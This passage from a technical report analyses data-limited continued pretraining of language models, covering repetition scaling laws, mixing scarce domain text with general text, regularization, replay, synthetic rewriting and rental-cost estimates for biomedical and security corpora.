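The best point is close to eight passes. Sixteen passes take twice the computing power and leave the model worse than four.

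A larger model would reach its lowest loss sooner, but that loss could still be lower than a smaller model's. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using three scaling laws to predict the best model for the same 500 million unique tokens and the same computing budget, then training each predicted model. A law that ignores repetition led to a model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes, with a perplexity of 20.4 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). The 2023 law led to 950 million parameters, seven passes and a perplexity of 19.3. The new law led to 2.2 billion parameters, three passes and a perplexity of 17.7.

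Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite in 2023, recommending smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that the 2023 team took from another group's experiments. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the 2023 scaling law to the 2023 team's own runs, it also favored larger models and fewer passes. Someone who starts from a released model is limited to the sizes available, but most developers release several. On this evidence, a group that is short of text should move to a larger model before adding many passes.

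### Mixing scarce text with general text

All of those runs repeated the whole corpus. Sedova and colleagues repeated only the scarce text and filled the rest of each run with general text that the model saw once. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia or scientific papers, in collections of 10 million to 2.5 billion tokens. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20.

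Their formula for effective data starts from *T* unique tokens of scarce text and a training run of *D* tokens, where *h* is the share of those *D* tokens that comes from the scarce text.

- The number of passes is *r* = *hD*/*T*.
- The scarce text is worth *D_T* = *T* × [1 + *r*₁ × (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))] tokens, where *r*₁ plays the same part as *R\** above.
- The whole run is worth (1 − *h*)*D* + *τD_T* tokens, where *τ* is the value of one scarce token relative to one general token, for predicting the scarce kind of text.

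The specialist security sources hold about half a billion tokens, so if they fill a tenth of a 50-billion-token run, the model sees them ten times. If we use *r*₁ = 7.75, which Lovelace and colleagues found by fitting the same curve to runs without general text, those ten passes are worth 3.2 billion tokens of new text. Raising the share to a fifth gives twenty passes, worth 4.0 billion.

The second ten passes therefore add 0.9 billion effective tokens of security text and displace 5 billion tokens of general text. This exchange helps only if a security token is worth at least 5.7 general ones. With *r*₁ = 13.97, the threshold drops to 2.7. Sedova and colleagues also include a penalty that grows with *h*, which would raise both thresholds somewhat.

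Scarce text can be repeated more times before the model overfits if it is mixed with general text, which keeps supplying new material. The formula is better for choosing a mixture than for predicting when overfitting begins. In the formula, the effective data always grows as the run continues at a fixed share *h*, but in the experiments the loss on scarce text eventually rose if the share was too high.

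Even for choosing mixtures, the formula is approximate. Following it typically wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture in hindsight, and 58% for a German model larger than any used to fit the formula. Sedova and colleagues found that a wide range of repetition counts gave nearly the same loss, especially for small collections, so an exact answer matters less than those figures suggest.

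They also tested whether it was better to repeat the best text or accept more text of lower quality. They ranked web documents with a quality classifier and built training sets from different bands of the ranking. The top 1% held 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, models using that set had a loss of 2.80, against 2.33 for models using the next 9%. When every band held ten times as much text, a narrow band just below the top stayed ahead throughout training.

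This affects how strict a classifier should be when it picks security pages from the web. The strict threshold that Yu and colleagues considered would have left less than a tenth as much text as the loose one they chose. The strict set might be better for a short run, but a long run would have to repeat it so often that the looser set could easily give better results, even with its irrelevant pages.

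### Why the best number ranges from three to twenty

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also mixed repeated text with unrepeated web text, and found much lower numbers.

| Repeated text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical | 3 to 4 |

The best number of passes correlated strongly with the lowest loss the model reached (−0.94), so text that a model predicts well can be repeated more times. The correlation with model size was 0.40, and with the amount of unique text, measured as a share of the run, only 0.02. The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the variation is between just four kinds of text. Mathematics may be more repeatable for some other reason that happens to go with low loss.

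Scarcity is probably one reason the two teams' results differ. Li and colleagues' unique text made up 2.5% to 10% of the run, while the smallest German collection that Sedova and colleagues used, 50 million tokens, made up 0.1% to 0.5%. Twenty passes over that German collection take at most a tenth of the run, but twenty passes over Li and colleagues' smallest collection would take half of it. Li and colleagues found that the share hardly mattered within their range, so this explanation works only if it matters more below 2.5%, which they didn't test. One result from Sedova and colleagues offers some support for this. With Wikipedia and scientific papers, the best number of passes was about 30 for their smallest collections and below seven when unique text made up 10% of the run, although the experiment's design ruled out more than six passes in the second case.

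The teams also got different results on model size because they held different things fixed. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models do best with fewer passes, while Li and colleagues found that they do best with slightly more. Sedova and colleagues compared models after the same number of training tokens, so a larger model had less text per parameter and overfitted sooner. Li and colleagues gave each model a token budget in proportion to its size, and its unique text grew with the budget. In Lovelace and colleagues' law, the penalty depends on *N*/*U*, which stays constant when text and model grow together.

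The results from Sedova and colleagues fit this explanation. For the 50-million-token German collection, the best share of training tokens was 9.5% for their 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for their 539-million-parameter model. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so those shares come to 19 and 20 passes over the collection. The larger model's best share was the highest they tested for it, so the true best could be higher.

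The kind of text must matter too. Much of what a model learns from German web pages is the language itself, and every page helps with that. Medical text consists more of separate facts, which may be why the model starts memorising sooner.

Both teams kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, although many practical runs lower it towards the end. When Li and colleagues lowered it, the model overfitted after fewer passes, and the earlier they started lowering it, the fewer passes it took. A group that plans to lower the learning rate for most of its run can therefore expect the best number of passes to be lower than the table shows.

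Li and colleagues also fixed the total amount of mathematics text in a run and replaced some of the new text with repeats. Four passes over a quarter as much text worked almost as well as using only new text. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two passes. Results for code and medical text also got worse as repeats replaced new text, so the 2023 rule that four passes do almost no harm does not hold for every field.

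Three or four passes is the better guide for the biomedical literature, which has tens of billions of tokens. The higher figures are more relevant to small collections such as laboratory protocols or hand-picked security writing, each about half a billion tokens, when the training run is many times longer than the collection.

### Regularization and ensembles

Weight decay is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training documents too closely. In the simplest version of Lovelace and colleagues' law, ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. It also raised the loss after a single pass, so it helps only when a group repeats its text enough. With 250 million unique tokens and a large training budget, the best model with the usual weight decay had three billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 23.1 after two passes. With strong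 weight decay, a one-billion-parameter model reached 20.3 after six passes.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* studies how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. With ordinary settings, the best loss was 3.75. With weight decay tuned, up to 30 times the usual value, the predicted limit was 3.43. The paper also tests ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text from different random starts. With ever more and ever larger models, the predicted limit was 3.17.

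The team estimates that ordinary training would need 5.2 times as much text to match that limit. The largest ensemble it trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. The smaller figure is safer to use because it doesn't rely on extending curves to infinite size.

The same team tried the approach in continued pretraining, which is closer to what most groups would do. It started with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and used only 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token mathematics corpus.

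| Training | Average on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| The same, updating the model after smaller batches of text | 34.5% |
| The same, with repetition | 35.8% |
| Eight such models averaged | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The team describes this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. That is generous, because the team tuned the settings for the small corpus but kept an earlier project's design for the run on the full corpus. Smaller batches alone added 3.9 points to the small-corpus run and might have improved the full-corpus run too. Repetition added only 1.3 points, and weight decay did not help. The largest gain, 4.8 points, came from averaging eight models, all of which must run every time the ensemble answers.

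Training a single model to imitate the ensemble can remove that last drawback. In the experiments that trained models from scratch, a 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The published results don't show whether this would work as well after continued pretraining. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, since a few billion tokens can contain most of the methods a model needs, whereas four billion tokens of medical papers leave out facts that appear only in other papers.

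### Replay and the timing of domain text

Developers usually add replay, which mixes general text into specialist training, to protect a model's general abilities. Kotha and Liang found that it can also improve the specialist ability. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, only 4 million of which were unique text from the target field. With general text mixed into the last stage, the models reached a loss that would otherwise have taken up to 1.87 times as much target text, though only 1.09 times as much for code.

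The effect held in a few tests on released models with eight billion parameters. In training on 200 million Basque tokens, replay raised accuracy on Basque questions by two points. It also raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 points. In both cases, the target material was probably rare in the model's original training data.

Replay helped less when the target text had appeared earlier in training. In a test on code, adding general text to the second stage of training no longer helped once three quarters of the target text had been moved into the first. A base model already trained on most English biomedical papers is in a similar position, so replay is still worth including, but mainly to preserve the model's other abilities.

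For two of the three fields that Kotha and Liang tried, moving some of the target text into the early stage worked better than replay alone. The best schedules matched the results of having 1.5 to 4.8 times as much target text and keeping it all for the end. Only the original developer can use such a schedule, because anyone who downloads a finished model cannot change its pretraining.

The learning rate mattered even more. Developers usually lower it to nearly zero before they release a model, and further training then has to raise it again. When Kotha and Liang used one continuous schedule and lowered the rate only at the end, the same target text had the effect of 2.8 to 9.9 times as much text. They ask developers to publish a checkpoint from before the final reduction, as the Allen Institute has done for OLMo 2. Such a checkpoint would help a hospital with a small corpus of its own notes,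 but it would help an attacker with a small hazardous corpus just as much, so developers assessing a release should treat an early checkpoint as more adaptable than the finished model.

### How rewriting works

Synthetic text goes further than repetition because it changes the words. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the source documents into passages.
2. Give each passage to a language model with an instruction, such as to restate it as a textbook page, a set of questions with answers, or a conversation.
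3. Discard results that are malformed, repetitive or off the subject.
4. Train the new model on what remains, usually together with the originals or with general text.

Suryanto and colleagues generated RedSage's security conversations in two steps. A planner model proposed skills that each passage could teach and formats for teaching them, and a second model then wrote the conversations. This turned 150 million tokens of source text into 353 million.

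The expansion varied widely by type of source. General reference pages, which average about 2,400 tokens, grew 5.5-fold. Write-ups and tutorials, which average 9,500 tokens, grew only 1.4-fold, so the conversations made from them must have left out much of their detail. The multiplier from one collection is therefore a poor guide to how much another would grow. The team used the conversations for fine-tuning, so its results don't show what the conversations would have added to continued pretraining.

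*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) first showed how much rewriting could add to a small set of documents. Its method, EntiGraph, used GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and books and write about how they were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, 350 times the original amount. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of questions about the documents correctly before training on the new text and 56.2% afterwards, without seeing the documents during the test. Training on the original documents alone did not help.

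*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on an earlier Kimi model, compared rewriting text with repeating it. A model trained for ten passes over the original encyclopedia text scored 23.8% on a test of short factual questions. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten different rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Each fact appeared ten times in training in all three cases, so the variety of wording probably accounts for much of the gain.

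Larger experiments suggest a limit on the share of rewritten text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Models trained only on rewritten web text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, models trained on a mixture with one third rewritten text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on ordinary web text. The team had plenty of web text, so a group with a small corpus might do better with a higher share of rewritten text.

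At EntiGraph's ratio, the 78 billion tokens in the middle biomedical estimate would become 27 trillion, three quarters of what Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. A count that includes synthetic text is therefore almost useless for measuring how much a field has published. Deduplication won't correct the count, because MinHash misses paraphrases. Any estimate needs to list source tokens and generated tokens separately.

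### Whether rewriting adds anything

A model often fails to learn a fact in usable form from a single statement of it. The extra tokens produced by rewriting can therefore help, even though they contain only what was in the source and what the rewriting model had already learned.

*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used invented biographies to show that rewriting a text can help a model use the facts in it. With one biography per person, a model could recite the text but answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly about people it had not practised answering questions about. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered more than nine in ten. The extra biographies contained no new facts, but they taught the model to connect each fact with the person instead of with the words that came before it.

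*Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a stricter test, in which all the information came from the same 200 million tokens. The team trained a 300-million-parameter model on those tokens, had it generate new text, and then trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The second model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained on the original text alone. The first model had therefore not learned everything it could from the original tokens. However, lower loss on web text does not necessarily mean the model knows more facts, and some of the gain may come from smoother predictions of common words.

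In most practical projects, the rewriting model is larger than the one being trained and adds outside knowledge, so some of the gain may not come from the source documents. In the EntiGraph experiment, the trained model scored 56.2%, while GPT-4 scored roughly 51% on the same questions without the documents, so the small model must have learned something from them. Few other projects report this comparison.

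The objection is right about anything that nobody wrote down. If a protocol leaves out how to handle a fragile sample, rewriting it a hundred times won't recover that information, although the rewriting model may fill the gap with a plausible guess, which could be wrong. Suryanto and colleagues filtered conversations for format, consistency and relevance, but a fluent mistake can pass all three checks, and a mistake that appears in several conversations is easier for the model to learn. A trainer would need to check details such as drug doses and affected software versions in the rewritten text against the source.

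Rewriting probably helps most with facts that appear in only one or two documents, because common facts already appear in many wordings. It is therefore more promising for new research, local guidelines and recent vulnerability records than for the main body of the medical literature.

### Practice on tasks that a program can check

Some skills are easier to learn by practice than by reading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded. The amount of practice then depends on how many tasks people or software can create, rather than on how much text exists.

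Computer security suits this well, since a program can check whether a player found the flag in a competition. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a project that trained Llama 3.1-8B on 5,000 automatically generated cryptography puzzles. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. Another project used a model to turn competition write-ups into simulated sessions, in which each action is followed by its result. Training on those sessions raised scores on three sets of challenges by 13.1 points. Both gains are far larger than the one to four points that most security models gained from training on more text, though the tests differ and both projects trained on material that closely resembled their tests.

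Mayoral-Vilches argues that neither published text nor automatic rewards show how professionals work, including their failed commands, their corrections and the limits a client sets. The company's dataset of 230,935 recorded sessions from users of its software is meant to fill that gap. The company offers the dataset to partners and selected customers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the shortage. The point about published text is still sound, because people who publish write-ups usually leave out most of what didn't work.

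Practice can't teach a model arbitrary facts, such as the contents of new vulnerability records, so those records remain useful even to a model with strong general skills.

Laboratory biology has far fewer tasks that a program can check. Software can test whether a calculation is right or whether a sequence should in theory have the intended properties, but testing a procedure means carrying it out, which can take days and costs money each time. Sun and colleagues avoided this by rewarding generated protocols for matching the steps of published ones. This training still depends on the supply of written protocols, and it would give a lower reward to a better method that nobody has published.

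## Comparing the supply of text with the cost of training

At late-2026 rental prices, training an eight-billion-parameter model for four passes over all the biomedical text a laboratory can obtain costs about $40,000. Doing the same with security text costs about $6,000. A group will run out of text before computing power only if its budget for the run exceeds the relevant figure. Both figures are about eight times higher for a trillion-parameter model, and much lower if only text new to the base model counts.

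### The supply in one table

The table uses the middle estimates, with the low and high values in brackets. Four passes is the top of the range that works best for medical text.

| Billions of tokens | Biomedicine | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Held anywhere, including behind paywalls | 230–280 | 12.5, plus uncounted commercial reports |
| Obtainable by a laboratory that keeps its data private | 78 (52–109) | 12.5 (2.8–37) |
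| Obtainable under open licences | 42 | 0.1 |
| Published since Qwen3's release in April 2025 | 11 | 2 |
| Training tokens from four passes over the laboratory's text, with one-fifth replay | 390 | 63 |
| Value of those four passes, in tokens of new text | 270–290 | 44–46 |

The biomedical column covers abstracts, articles and preprints. Patents and laboratory protocols would raise the laboratory's 78 billion tokens to about 100 billion.

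A recent base model has probably seen most of this text, so the figures in the last row are much too high for it. The row for text published since April 2025 is a better guide.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers usually estimate the cost of training with a simple rule,

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters (those that take part in processing each token) and *D* is the number of training tokens. An operation is one multiplication or addition. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

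The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text the model processes at once gets longer. In a model with 36 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide (the shape of Qwen3-8B), it adds about 8% to the total for sequences of 4,096 tokens and 60% for sequences of 32,768. Suryanto and colleagues set the longer length for RedSage, so their computation could be considerably higher than the rule's estimate. They also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but raises the six operations to about eight.

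Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, according to its technical report. By the rule, training on a token therefore costs only four times as much as it does for an eight-billion-parameter model. In practice the ratio is higher, because the chips must hold all trillion parameters and spend time passing data to one another. Newer trillion-parameter models may use more or fewer parameters per token, which changes the cost in proportion.

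### What a run costs

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that many groups still train on, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Real runs reach only part of that speed, and 40% is a good result. The calculation below is for one pass of an eight-billion-parameter model over the openly licensed articles in PubMed Central, which hold about 36.8 billion tokens.

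- 6 × 8 billion × 36.8 billion = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations
- 40% of 989 trillion = 396 trillion operations a second
- 1.8 × 10²¹ / 396 trillion = 4.5 million seconds, or about 1,200 hours on one H100

Rental prices vary with the contract and the month. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By 28 November another measure was $2.95, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Large cloud companies charge more. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists prepaid blocks of time from Amazon at $5.97 an hour.

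At $3 an hour, the single pass over the open articles costs about $3,700. The table gives the cost of that run and of two longer ones. The calculation for Kimi K2 is based on a guess that the chips reach only 20% of their peak speed.

| Run | Training tokens | Eight-billion-parameter model | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open PubMed Central articles, one pass | 36.8 billion | 1,200 hours, $3,700 | 9,900 hours, $30,000 |
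| Security text, four passes with replay | 63 billion | 2,100 hours, $6,300 | 17,000 hours, $51,000 |
| Biomedical text, four passes with replay | 390 billion | 13,000 hours, $39,000 | 105,000 hours, $315,000 |

Even the longest run is small compared with pretraining from scratch. It uses about 1% as many tokens as Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3-8B-Base, and less than half the computation Kandpal and colleagues used to train a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

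Newer chips wouldn't necessarily make these runs cheaper. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, but in late November it rented for $9.52 an hour, more than three times the H100's price. Its main advantage is more memory.

Memory determines how many chips a group has to rent at once. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their updates and the running averages that guide the updates. An eight-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on one H100. A server with eight H100s would finish the 1,200-GPU-hour run in a little over six days. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, which would fill 200 H100s and leave no working space.

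Groups can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Suryanto and colleagues did this in a further experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. This method generally adds less new knowledge than full training does.

A large cluster may also be hard to find at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search early that year for 64 H100s or similar chips, when half the providers had none left. The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, though the H100 price was still rising slightly in late November.

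The cost of the final run also excludes earlier runs, which teams use to try different settings and mixtures, and some of which fail. Touchent and colleagues trained seven versions of their biomedical model on the same number of tokens, so the best one accounted for a seventh of the computation. If a project uses three times as much computation as its final run, and that run is the longest in the table, the project costs about $120,000 for the small model and $950,000 for Kimi K2.

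Staff often cost more than computing power. Two engineers working for six months would cost $200,000, assuming each costs an employer $200,000 a year. That is more than 50 times the price of a single pass over the open articles. The largest expense is therefore likely to be the people who collect and clean the text for a small model, but computing power for a trillion-parameter model.

Later training stages take comparatively little compute. In the RedSage project, fine-tuning on conversations and then on preferred answers took about 576 of the 4,096 total chip-hours, or 14%.

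### A university project that stopped early

By contrast, Suryanto and colleagues, an academic group, trained RedSage on only five of the 20 portions of their web corpus, stopping there "to control training cost". They had an allocation on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy, and used 32 A100s, the generation of chip before the H100. Leonardo limited each job to 24 hours, of which about 20 went to training, and each job processed one portion. The five portions took about 3,200 chip-hours.

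At the same rate, the other 15 portions would have taken about 9,600 A100-hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous training. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100, so the same work would take about 3,000 H100-hours and cost $9,000 to rent, roughly two weeks of an engineer's pay at the salary assumed above. But a university group often can't spend salary money on chips. It has to apply for supercomputer hours, and its grant may cover researchers but not chip rental. A lack of compute can therefore limit the group's training even when renting the chips would cost a company little.

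The project also provides a check on the cost rule. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 11.7 billion tokens takes 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Over 3,200 chip-hours, that is about 16% of an A100's usual peak speed, compared with the 40% assumed in the table. Long sequences and gradient checkpointing could explain much of the gap, because they add work that the rule doesn't count. For a group that trains the same way, the small-model costs would be about two and a half times as high, or roughly $100,000 for the full biomedical run.

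The team ran out of budget with text left over, but the next fifteen portions might have added little, since the first five raised the average security score by less than two points. The team's settings held back 1% of each portion to measure loss. Comparing the model from each stage on one common set of held-back documents would show whether it was still improving when training stopped.

### Testing which limit binds

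A group can find out which resource it lacks by running small experiments before it pays for a long run.

1. Hold back a set of documents from the field, preferably ones published after the base model's cutoff, and remove any near-copies of them from the training text.
2. Train on a random half of the corpus, for as many passes as the group expects to make over the whole corpus. Tune the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, then measure the loss on the held-back documents.
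3. Double the computation by making twice as many passes over the same half.
4. Return to the original amount of computation and spread it over the whole corpus, so that the model sees twice as much text half as many times.
5. Compare the two improvements in loss. Repeat each run with a different random order, to see how much the loss varies by chance.

A group is compute-bound if more passes over its existing text help and more text doesn't, and data-bound if only more text helps. If both help, the group should compare the cost of each improvement. If neither helps, the model had probably already learned the material or is too small to hold more of it. Buying chips or collecting similar documents would then be a waste, and a better base model or a different kind of training is more promising.

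Lovelace and colleagues fitted a curve for the value of repeated text with ordinary weight decay. The table gives the amount of new text each run would be worth according to this curve, as a multiple of the smaller corpus's size.

| Passes at the start | Value at the start | Twice the passes | Twice the text, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
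| 16 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 11.2 |

Doubling the computation helps more than doubling the text up to about nine passes over the text, after which doubling the text helps more. The curve ignores overfitting, so the real changeover comes sooner. For medical text, it could come at around four passes, because more than three or four tend to do harm.

The closest published example is the mathematics experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, in which eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outscored one model trained on the full 73 billion. At two passes each, the eight models would have processed 64 billion training tokens, so they probably used an amount of computation at least comparable to the full run. In this case, computation substituted for most of the missing text.

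Each doubling of the number of models helped less than the last. Going from one model to two added 3.0 percentage points, and going from two to four added 1.6. Going from four to eight added 0.2, and the score on one of the three tests fell. By then the group had gained nearly all that this method could get from 4 billion tokens, and new text would probably have helped more than additional models.

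The same project shows why tuning has to come before concluding that only more text can help. With standard settings and 200 million tokens of web text, making a model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1. Much stronger weight decay brought an improvement that would otherwise have required about twice as much text.

Short experiments can still mislead, because a run of 16 passes may overfit in a way that a four-pass trial doesn't show. At least one trial should therefore use the full number of passes on a smaller sample of text. Trials should also include a few questions or tasks the group cares about, because a model can lower its loss just by learning a field's style.

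### How the answer changes with budget and field

At $3 an hour, training on a billion tokens costs about $100 for the eight-billion-parameter model and $800 for Kimi K2. Four passes over the available text would supply 390 billion biomedical and 63 billion security training tokens. The table compares these totals with the number of tokens that different budgets would buy.

| Rental budget for the final run | Model | Training tokens it buys | Limit in biomedicine | Limit in security |
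|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Eight billion parameters | 10 billion | Compute | Compute |
| $30,000 | Eight billion parameters | 300 billion | Compute, narrowly | Text |
| $30,000 | Kimi K2 | 37 billion | Compute | Compute |
| $1 million | Eight billion parameters | 10 trillion | Text | Text |
| $1 million | Kimi K2 | 1.2 trillion | Text | Text |

These boundaries exist across the full range of text estimates, but their location is uncertain. For the small model, the changeover falls between $26,000 and $55,000 in biomedicine, depending on whether the low or high estimate is used. In security the range is proportionally wider, from $1,400 to $19,000, because the estimate depends heavily on which web pages count as security text.

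A group that starts from a recent base model may reach the limit much sooner. Four passes over the biomedical text published since April 2025, with replay, come to 55 billion training tokens and cost about $5,600 with the small model. The equivalent for security costs about $1,000. Beyond those amounts, the group is mostly paying to train on text that the model has probably seen before, even if the group still has tens of billions of unused tokens.

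More money can't easily fix that. If writers charged ten cents a word, a billion tokens of new text would cost $75 million, about 750,000 times the cost of training the small model on it once. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote existing pretraining data even low wages would cost billions of dollars. A company might license a publisher's archive for much less per word, but only because somebody has already paid for the writing.

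### Whether synthetic text counts as data or compute

Generating synthetic text can take more compute than training on it. A model performs about two operations per active parameter to generate a token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Training an eight-billion-parameter model once on that token takes 48 billion. Generation therefore takes about three times as much compute, before allowing for the slower speed at which models usually generate text and for output that the group discards.

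A security group could expand its half a billion tokens of specialist text tenfold by having a model rewrite them, using one the size of the model that Suryanto and colleagues used for their conversations. At 20% of peak speed, generating the 5 billion tokens would cost about $2,900, and training on them once would cost another $500. The group would then have more than five billion tokens if it counts the rewritten text as data, and text would no longer look scarce, but it would still have only half a billion if it counts the rewriting as compute spent on the original text.

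Rewriting is usually more accurately counted as compute than as new data, because the source documents still limit which facts the rewritten text can reliably contain. The exception is when the model doing the rewriting can supply many facts that the model being trained lacks, which makes it another source of data. Counting rewriting as compute also makes the test for a data-bound run stricter, since repetition, tuning and rewriting must all have stopped helping. Few groups have reached that point with a corpus.

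Text is becoming scarcer relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that spending on pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. This trend may not hold every year for groups that rent their chips. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a fixed budget bought 28% less computation.
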